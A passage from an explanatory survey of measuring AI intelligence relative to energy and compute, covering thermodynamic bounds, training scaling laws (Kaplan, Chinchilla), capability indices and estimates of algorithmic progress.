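where P is the average power the system draws, so a lower Φ is better. Perrier intends it for comparisons such as the same neural network running on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip, which wastes less energy moving data around. Like other ratios, it can rank a pocket calculator above a far more capable system that draws more power. The systems must also have the same amount of time. A machine that takes twice as long to use the same energy on the same tasks draws half the power, so its Φ is half as large.

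Perrier then derives a physical minimum for Φ from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 joules of heat. Here T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a task requires N irreversible operations and the hardware uses F times the minimum energy for each, the total is F × N × k_B T ln 2. Perrier also assumes that intelligence can be at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, so that I ≤ α × N. Over a period τ (here ordinary time), N cancels and

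Φ ≥ F × k_B T ln 2 ÷ (α × τ).

An engineer can therefore lower the minimum by wasting less energy in the hardware, which reduces F, or by getting more intelligence from each irreversible operation, which raises α.

This argument depends on the assumed link between intelligence and irreversible operations. Perrier's reason for assuming it is that planning merges possible histories and overwrites memory, and a system cannot undo either without using energy. But *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) argues that a neural network could in principle reversibly perform its linear operations, which make up most of its arithmetic. Only the nonlinear steps between them unavoidably use energy. A designer could then reduce N without changing any of the network's answers. This would leave I the same, could raise α, and would lower the minimum energy. Perrier acknowledges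 that it is unclear how generally the approach applies.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system produces per nat of information it processes irreversibly (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By this definition, a system that needs more irreversible processing to do the same work is less intelligent, whereas in Perrier's bound, more irreversible processing allows more intelligence.

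### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, avoid a single score and propose separate measures for learning and control. The measure for learning is

information gained about the environment ÷ energy used.

Suppose an agent is in one of 1,024 equally likely mazes. If it works out which one, it gains 10 bits of information. If it uses 5 joules to do so, its efficiency is 2 bits per joule. Only new information counts, so an agent that already knew which maze it was in would gain nothing.

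The measure for control uses *empowerment*, the amount of information an agent's actions can convey to its later sensor readings. A robot arm that can reliably reach eight distinguishable positions has 3 bits of empowerment. If moving it takes 6 joules on average, the arm scores half a bit per joule.

These figures depend on which uses of energy are counted. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend including computing and sensing as well as motors. They also warn about "free control", where an agent that waits while the world changes seems to exert influence without using energy. To prevent this, researchers must either count all the energy used or state how much energy doing nothing would have used.

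Landauer's principle limits learning to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, but only if the energy used to blank the memory is counted. An agent given blank memory could copy information into it reversibly and release almost no heat, because whoever blanked the memory had already used the energy. The copying would also have to be extremely slow, so Takahashi and Hayashi want reports to give bits per second as well.

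Neither measure shows whether the information or control is useful. An agent may learn a lot about a maze and never reach the exit. *bits per joule a thermodynamic framework for intelligence*, a plain-language post about the proposal, points out that maximizing empowerment is closely related to seeking power, so a high control score is not always desirable.

### Why each extra joule buys less

Takahashi and Hayashi measure how many fewer bits a language model needs to encode a test text, because it has no known maze to identify. They compare two publicly available Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. On the LAMBADA test, the model with 410 million parameters needs 3.44 bits per token and the one with 1 billion needs 2.98. On a billion tokens of text, the larger model would save about 450 million bits. They estimate that it took 4.4 billion more joules to train, so it saves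 about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

That figure is useful only for comparison with others calculated by the same rules. With a trillion tokens of text instead of a billion, the same two models would have achieved 100 bits per joule. The energy estimate is based on parameter counts and an assumed hardware efficiency, and it excludes running the models afterwards. In compression, a bit saved on a routine phrase also counts as much as one saved on the crucial step of a proof.

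Takahashi and Hayashi then ask how the gain changes as training compute, C, increases. They assume a common form of scaling law, in which the bits needed per token are

ℓ(C) = ℓ∞ + a × C^(−α).

Here ℓ∞ is a floor that more compute cannot lower, a and α are constants (α is unrelated to Perrier's), and training energy is proportional to C. Over a test text of N tokens, the derivative gives

gain per added joule ∝ N × a × α × C^(−(α+1)).

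If α is 0.05, training with ten times as much compute reduces the gain from the next joule by a factor of about 11. Most of this decline would occur even if every tenfold increase in compute brought the same improvement, as with systems A and B earlier. Each increase would use ten times as much energy as the one before, so the gain per joule would fall tenfold. The power law makes the decline only slightly steeper.

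The result follows from the assumed scaling law, not from thermodynamics. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute diminishing returns to how algorithms converge and to hardware losses, since today's training is far from Landauer's limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts current hardware at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule and the limit for ordinary, irreversible computing at about 3 × 10¹⁹. Hardware could therefore become roughly three million times more efficient before reaching that limit. This would multiply the gain per joule at every level of compute, but as compute increased, the gain would still fall just as steeply.

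## Training scaling laws: what more compute buys

The scaling law that Takahashi and Hayashi assumed comes from experiments on language models. Researchers have trained hundreds of these models at different sizes and found that prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. The formulas don't directly predict what a model will be able to do. But many researchers expect more compute to keep producing more capable systems, and some expected this before anyone had fitted the formulas.

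### The scaling hypothesis

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who plan as if their computers will never improve build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps until somebody overtakes them with far more computation. In chess, a program using massive search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

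Sutton recommends search and learning because, unlike many methods, they keep improving as compute grows. He doesn't claim that compute is enough by itself. In the example of two invented systems at the start, he would tell researchers to work on B even while A is ahead, because B gains more from each tenfold increase in compute.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern goes further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks for more sophisticated behavior to emerge. The weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind at the time, is that compute matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind. GPT-3 was good evidence for the strong version. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design,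 yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in a prompt without specific training to do so.

### Kaplan's power laws

The formulas behind this optimism came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured each model's *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

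The loss depended strongly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, but very little on the network's shape. Making a network 40 times wider relative to its depth changed the loss by only a few percent. When Kaplan and colleagues divided the compute in the best way between model size and training, they found

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05,

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The exponent is very small. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a millionfold. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, the formula gives:

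| Compute | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 0.18 |

The last improvement takes 900,000 extra units of compute, compared with 9 for the first, and brings little more than half the benefit. The loss must level off above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

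They recommended using most new compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this seems to contradict their other exponents, since the loss falls faster with more data (0.095) than with more parameters (0.076). But the data exponent describes a large model trained on limited text. When text is plentiful, the number of training steps matters instead, and the part of the loss that comes from too few steps shrinks with an exponent of 0.76, so a little more training reduces it substantially.

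### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made a different recommendation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best balance of model size and training data. In the simplest, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. All three methods suggested that parameters and data should grow about equally, so ten times the compute should go into a model roughly three times larger, trained on roughly three times as much text.

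Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers lower it during training, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for runs of every length, so their measurements partway through a run made short training look worse than it was. This distorted the comparison between size and data. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

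To test the new recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. On BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks. Some of the gain came from a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of using a smaller model and more data.

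In their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to all their results:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with perfect prediction, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

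Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published numbers in this formula were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from a chart, using the position and color of each dot, and the formula fitted them badly. Its reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to inflate the data term by about 13%. Besiroglu and colleagues give a corrected version:

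loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366.

The faulty formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale. The corrected formula implies about 20, which matches the ratio Chinchilla used and the estimates from the other two methods, so the correction supports the main finding.

The corrected formula also shows how much compute the better balance saves. The first two models below are real and the other two are invented.

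| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 |
| Model P | 46 billion | 920 billion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Model Q | 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 1.97 |

By the approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Chinchilla used slightly more compute than Gopher, although Hoffmann and colleagues count the two as equal. Model P matches Gopher with half the compute and no new kind of network. Chinchilla's well-known scaling result is therefore a finding about efficiency.

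"Compute-optimal" here refers only to training. Model Q needs almost 30% more training compute than Chinchilla to reach the same loss, but half as much compute for every token it processes afterwards. Beyond about 2.4 trillion tokens of use, Model Q therefore needs less compute in total. A developer who expects many users should train a smaller model for longer than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

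The floor also changes how severe the diminishing returns look. If developers balance size and data well, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with an exponent of about 0.18. Ten times the compute removes a third of that part, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute rather than a million. But Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.16 above the floor, and no amount of compute would remove the other 1.82. The floor is an estimate from the fit, since nobody has trained a model that reached it.

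### From loss to capability

Loss is a poor guide to the abilities people want from a model, such as answering questions or writing programs. The corrected formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only about 1% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. Seventy-three competitive forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best model would reach 63.4% on MMLU in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that score more than a year earlier.

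Gwern explains how a tiny improvement in loss can matter a lot. Suppose one model guesses at random between "he" and "she", and another always works out the right pronoun. Their average losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character, because few characters in a text depend on the choice. Early in training, a model learns spelling and common words, which greatly reduces its loss. The mistakes that remain are rarer and increasingly concern logic, facts and people's motives, so Gwern thinks removing the last bits of loss is the most valuable.

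This is plausible, but it doesn't specify which ability appears at which loss, and Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's new abilities quantitatively. He also says GPT-3 had half the loss of GPT-2, 1.73 against 3.3, but the comparison seems to mix units, because the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 appears to be in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss would be about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter, not half. By Kaplan's exponent, a drop of that size would take about 300 times as much compute, which is believable for a model with 117 times as many parameters.

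Tests can also make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If its chance of success on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 35% and then to 60%. Someone who tested the model only on the whole task might think it had suddenly acquired a new ability.

Loss could keep falling without models gaining new abilities. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an early skeptical post, accepted that bigger models would be useful but predicted that they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. That prediction now looks wrong, since later models solve mathematics problems on which GPT-2 would have scored zero. However, developers have also changed how they train and run models, so these successes don't prove that lower loss alone was enough to produce them.

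### Altman's logarithm

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He says these resources are mainly training compute, data and inference compute, and cites scaling laws as the evidence.

The claim that intelligence "equals" the logarithm of resources makes sense only if it means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same *amount* of intelligence. It cannot be literally true, because the logarithm depends on the units. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has a base-10 logarithm of 26, but the same run measured in petaFLOP-days is about 1.2 million, which has a logarithm of about 6. Taken literally, the claim would mean that ten times as much compute makes the model 4% more intelligent if compute is measured in FLOP and 16% more intelligent if it is measured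 in petaFLOP-days.

Scaling laws don't directly support Altman's claim that intelligence rises by equal steps with each tenfold increase in resources. Under Kaplan's formula, each tenfold increase removes less loss than the one before. The logarithm of the loss does fall by the same amount each time, and Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro rise by 0.79 per tenfold increase. But calling either of these measures "intelligence" because it produces a straight line would make the claim true by definition. Altman doesn't name a unit of intelligence, so to test the claim, someone would have to choose one for independent reasons and then plot it against resources.

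Total resources also don't determine the result on their own. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with the same amount of compute but performed differently. Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, so any relationship between resources and intelligence must keep changing.

### Do test scores have equal steps?

Altman also wrote that the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus objects that this assumes intelligence can be measured in equal units, which nobody has shown. It cites the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones, as with length. IQ does not meet this condition because it only shows where a person stands relative to a group. The Mohs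 scale of mineral hardness does not meet it either, because its steps are unequal. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

Suppose three models use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. One person gives them intelligence scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 1, 10 and 100. Both scales put the models in the same order, so ranking the models can't show which scale is right. But intelligence rises with the logarithm of compute on the first scale and in proportion to compute on the second, and a curve of economic value against intelligence would also have a different shape on each.

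People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which a defender might take as evidence that the tests measure one underlying thing. Notes from the Circus responds with a 2006 model by the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues, in which separate abilities help one another develop and so produce the same correlations. This is a good objection to Altman's talk of linear increases, but it does little to weaken a forecast about a named test, because someone can predict an AI model's score on MMLU-Pro without assuming that intelligence is a quantity.

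### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model a capability and every test a difficulty, and assume that

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and s is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because the tests had many models in common, the fit allows comparisons between models that never took the same test.

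On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. On an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and s = 1, GPT-4 should score 83% and GPT-5 93%. On a hard test with a difficulty of 2.5 and s = 4, they should score 3% and 65%. The same gap in capability produces a difference of 10 points on the easy test and 62 on the hard one.

Unlike percentage points, the capability scale has equal steps in one sense, because an equal increase always adds the same amount to the log-odds on a given test. Its zero and unit size are still arbitrary (Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, a test of common sense), so it would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4. The published Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and different numbering.

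The equal steps come from the assumed curve, so they don't resolve Michell's objection. Ho and colleagues also admit that one number doesn't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test involving images, and Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Still, the single number works surprisingly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average in tests with more than 40 scores.

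Ho and colleagues also compared the scale with *time horizons*, a measure used by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Capability closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to tasks about 48 times as long. This gives the unit some practical meaning, but it doesn't show which scale is the natural one. In data up to late 2025, the capability of the best models rose linearly by about 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons of about 7.6-fold a year.

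### Capability against training compute

Ho and colleagues used no information about compute to build their scale, so comparing the scale with compute isn't circular. But it is hard to find out how much compute each model used.

Mertens and colleagues ran the largest recent regression of capability on compute. Training compute accounts for only about a third of the differences in capability among their 809 models, although it is the main factor at the frontier. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With equal compute, if the less efficient model scored 50%, the other would score about 78%. Compute matters more at the frontier because the amount used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which outweighs a 41-fold difference in efficiency.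 Relative to other models from the same developer, GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than Llama 2 70B did.

Their count also leaves out some compute, because it includes only a model's own parameters and training tokens. If a small model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher", the count omits the teacher's training, so the small model looks more efficient than it would if the count included both models' training.

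Training compute alone no longer reliably ranks the best models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 only 2.09. The small reasoning model o1-mini also outscores GPT-4.5, at 2.16. These results don't contradict the scaling laws, which describe how loss changes with compute when the training method stays the same. GPT-5 had newer training methods and could use more compute on each answer.

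Researchers know even less about the closed models of 2026. The data in Mertens and colleagues' regression end in March 2025. Companies rarely publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate training compute with the usual formula, so outsiders have to infer it from other information. For example, Epoch AI used its own estimates of training costs and reports about OpenAI's expenses to break down the company's 2024 compute spending. It also had to separate final training runs from the experiments that prepared for them. A graph of capability against compute for 2026 models would depend heavily on such estimates, and on whether they include experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data.

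### Logical compute

A more basic complaint is that compute in a scaling law is an idealized quantity. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, a paper from March 2026, calls it *logical compute*, meaning the calculation a model would need in a standard form, with every parameter active and the same numerical precision throughout. The law does not include the time, electricity and engineering it takes to supply that calculation. In the paper's notation,

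power × time = logical compute ÷ efficiency.

Energy efficiency depends on the chips, the numerical precision, the design of the network and the software that keeps thousands of processors busy. If engineers double it, the same training run takes half the energy, and the scaling law doesn't change.

Kaplan's formula supports this reading. Its compute variable is an estimate of the minimum compute a run would have needed if the model had processed very little text before each update. In practice, developers process more text per update so that many processors can work in parallel, which uses more compute but finishes sooner. The exponent of 0.05 therefore describes an idealized run that would have been too slow to be practical.

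The paper then calculates how fast loss falls if a developer has the same amount of power every year. It uses an exponent of 0.063 for the part of the loss above the floor. Over ten years, that part would shrink by 14% with no gains in efficiency, by 25% if efficiency doubled every two years, and by 31% if it doubled every 16 months. Steady progress along a scaling law can therefore depend on a great deal of engineering to improve efficiency, which the law doesn't include.

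This is a useful way to interpret the law, but the paper reports no new measurements. Its title slightly overstates the case, since a developer can keep scaling for some time by buying more chips and power. Logical compute is also hard to define for a network that uses only some of its parameters on each token. The paper would compare such a network with an equivalent standard one, but usually nobody has trained that equivalent.

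Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, want to exclude a different kind of compute, the kind that teaches the model nothing. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same problem several times and learns from the differences between good and bad attempts. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, but the attempts still use compute. Wang and colleagues propose skipping such problems with a predictor that itself takes little compute. If only a quarter of the problems were useful, a perfect predictor would save up to three-quarters of the compute. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that scaling laws would work better if they counted only this "informative compute". However, what counts as informative depends on the task and changes as the model learns.

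### Scaling laws and the definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence doesn't take compute into account, so diminishing returns don't matter under it. A model with a lower loss is better at predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues found that improvements on web pages carried over to books and Wikipedia, where the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount. This is some evidence of breadth, but only in predicting text. A scaling law can't show that the model would also collect more reward in the huge range of environments that Legg and Hutter have in mind.

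Under Yudkowsky's original division, a model that used ten times the compute to cut the loss by 11% would almost certainly count as less intelligent than its smaller predecessor, like the growing AI in the earlier example. Hanson's approach suits the evidence much better, because Hoffmann's formula is a production function, with parameters and data as inputs and loss as a (negative) output. It separates the inefficiency of a poor mix of inputs from that of a poor algorithm, which division would combine. A better algorithm would change the curve, but Gopher and Chinchilla lie on roughly the same one, and Gopher fell behind mainly because its developers chose a worse mix of parameters and data.

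By the corrected scaling formula, a model as large as Gopher could reach Chinchilla's loss with about 540 billion tokens, less than 40% of what Chinchilla needed, but it would use over 50% more compute. Under Chollet's formula, using more tokens lowers a model's score but using more compute does not, so the larger model would score higher than Chinchilla if the two started with similar priors. As before, though, the test text closely resembles the training text, so the result is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks.

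Achille and Soatto would ask how long a trained model takes to solve a problem. Loss doesn't measure this, and a larger model needs more compute for each token. Chinchilla needs only a quarter as much compute per token as Gopher, an advantage that training compute doesn't show. But a model can lose that advantage if it writes ten times as many tokens before answering.

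## Algorithmic progress: the same capability from less compute

Scaling laws assume a fixed training method, but developers keep improving their methods, so a given result takes less compute each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. To measure it, they fix a level of performance, find the least compute that reaches it in successive years and take the ratio. If a score takes 900 units of compute one year and 300 the next, methods have become three times as efficient. Any estimate of effective compute depends on how well researchers measure this ratio.

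### AlexNet, seven years later

Hernandez and Brown counted a network as matching AlexNet when it put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test pictures. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network and the most efficient in their study, reached that level with 1/44 of the compute used to train AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as much compute. A 44-fold gain in seven years means the compute required halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, chips improving at the historical rate known as Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient.

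Small training choices affected the measured gain. AlexNet trained for 90 passes over the data, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A smoother learning-rate schedule often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient, though it hardly changed their final accuracy.

The choice of target can matter far more. Using other data, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* estimates that the compute required halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy (counting only the first guess) and every 0.67 months for a target of 88%. These rates are equivalent to reductions of about threefold and almost 250,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old networks can reach an easy target with more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little.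 But a hard target may be out of their reach with almost any amount of compute, which makes all the progress seem to come from better algorithms.

### Three times a year, six or sixty

For language models, researchers mostly infer the rate of algorithmic progress from published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. It starts from Hoffmann's formula for loss but lets the *effective* numbers of parameters and training tokens grow exponentially over time, even if the real numbers stay the same. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply. If better methods halved the parameters needed every 24 months and the tokens needed every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

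Ho and colleagues' best estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8.4 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. Extrapolating the best estimate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues warn that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

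In 2025, Ho and colleagues made a new estimate with the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

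This figure depends heavily on which Llama models are used to calculate k. It is fourfold a year with Llama 2 alone and 20-fold with Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 models gained the least from extra compute, so using them means attributing more of the field's progress to algorithms. Including statistical error, the estimates range from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50 a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly later developers can reduce the training compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. For each of 12 score levels on an index that averages ten tests, Scher fitted a line to the models that had set new records for the least training compute. The rates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The median was 16-fold, and an average using weights he chose was about 60-fold. His overall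 guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the truth lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

One reader objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had caused this result. Developers had used unusually large amounts of compute on both, which makes any later model look efficient. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median did not change, so the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still distrusted a method whose results varied so much, and pointed out that developers may have tuned later models to do well on the tests. But the two made similar forecasts of how much less compute developers would need a year later to match a particular DeepSeek model. Scher expected 20 times less, and the reader expected about 13 times less.

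The three estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The estimate of three covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. The other two use test scores, which also reflect later stages such as reinforcement learning. The 2025 frontier estimate excludes models known to be distilled, meaning trained on a larger model's outputs, whereas Scher includes them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the larger model's own training.

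Including them is reasonable when measuring catch-up, because a later developer can often use the outputs of existing models. It would be misleading when measuring progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to copy. A rate of 60-fold a year is therefore useful for estimating how quickly a dangerous capability might spread, but not how quickly the best models would improve with a fixed amount of compute.

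All these estimates are also limited by the difficulty of separating the effect of better methods from that of growing compute, because both have increased together. The 2024 model also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Mertens and colleagues did allow for differences between developers, and the 7.5-fold gain they found works out at nearly fourfold a year. In the Epoch AI post, a researcher who also worked on the 2024 estimate now guesses tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

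### Gains that appear only at large scale

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with how language models have changed. It implies a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests two explanations. Training data has improved, through filtered web pages and artificial text aimed at particular tasks, among other things, and some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

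The main evidence for the second explanation comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the target became stricter. They also tested smaller improvements, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding a word's position. Most of these saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the combined improvements achieved only a 7.9-fold saving over the LSTM, rather than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for untested improvements, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 estimate.

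They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold, the Chinchilla balance of parameters and data reduces it another 3.7-fold, and everything else reduces it about 2.6-fold. The combined gain is roughly 3,360-fold over 11 years, or 2.1-fold a year. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

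If the gain from a better algorithm depends on scale, efficiency and scale are not separate causes of progress. Suppose that a new method using 10²⁰ FLOP matches an old one using 10 times as much compute, and that at 10²² FLOP it matches the old one using 40 times as much. A developer who moves from the old method at 10²⁰ FLOP to the new one at 10²² gets a result that would have taken the old method 4 × 10²³ FLOP, so effective compute has grown 4,000-fold. An analyst who counts the extra compute first will credit 100-fold to compute and 40-fold to the algorithm, while one who counts the algorithm first will credit 10-fold to the algorithm and 400-fold to compute. Both are correct, and the data don't favor either order.

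The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token. The series gains 63% in efficiency a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its rate of progress relative to them is zero. The efficiency gain over LSTMs grows as compute is added, even without any new inventions.

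No single multiplier can describe progress at every size of training run. A university lab may have gained much less from a decade of new algorithms than a company at the frontier. The size of this gap is uncertain because the LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the headline figures are extrapolated from them by about five orders of magnitude. A better training recipe for large LSTMs could also narrow the gap.

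### Capability per parameter and per watt

Other researchers measure how much capability developers get from each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. If a 7-billion-parameter model performs as well as a reference model with 14 billion, its density is 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the Tsinghua University group behind the law fitted a trend to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, density grows more than 12-fold a year.

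Density is useful to someone who wants to run a model on a phone, but it doesn't count the compute spent on training. The invented model Q, for example, would have twice Chinchilla's density despite taking more compute to train. Developers can therefore raise density by training small models for longer.

The trend does not hold for every ability either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how well 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 recalled facts. Ten times as many parameters added about 15 percentage points to a model's accuracy, so doubling them added about 4.5. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a given size should have gained 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or about 15 points a year. The actual change was less than 2 points a year and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smaller models have become much better at reasoning tests, but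 they apparently cannot store many more facts.

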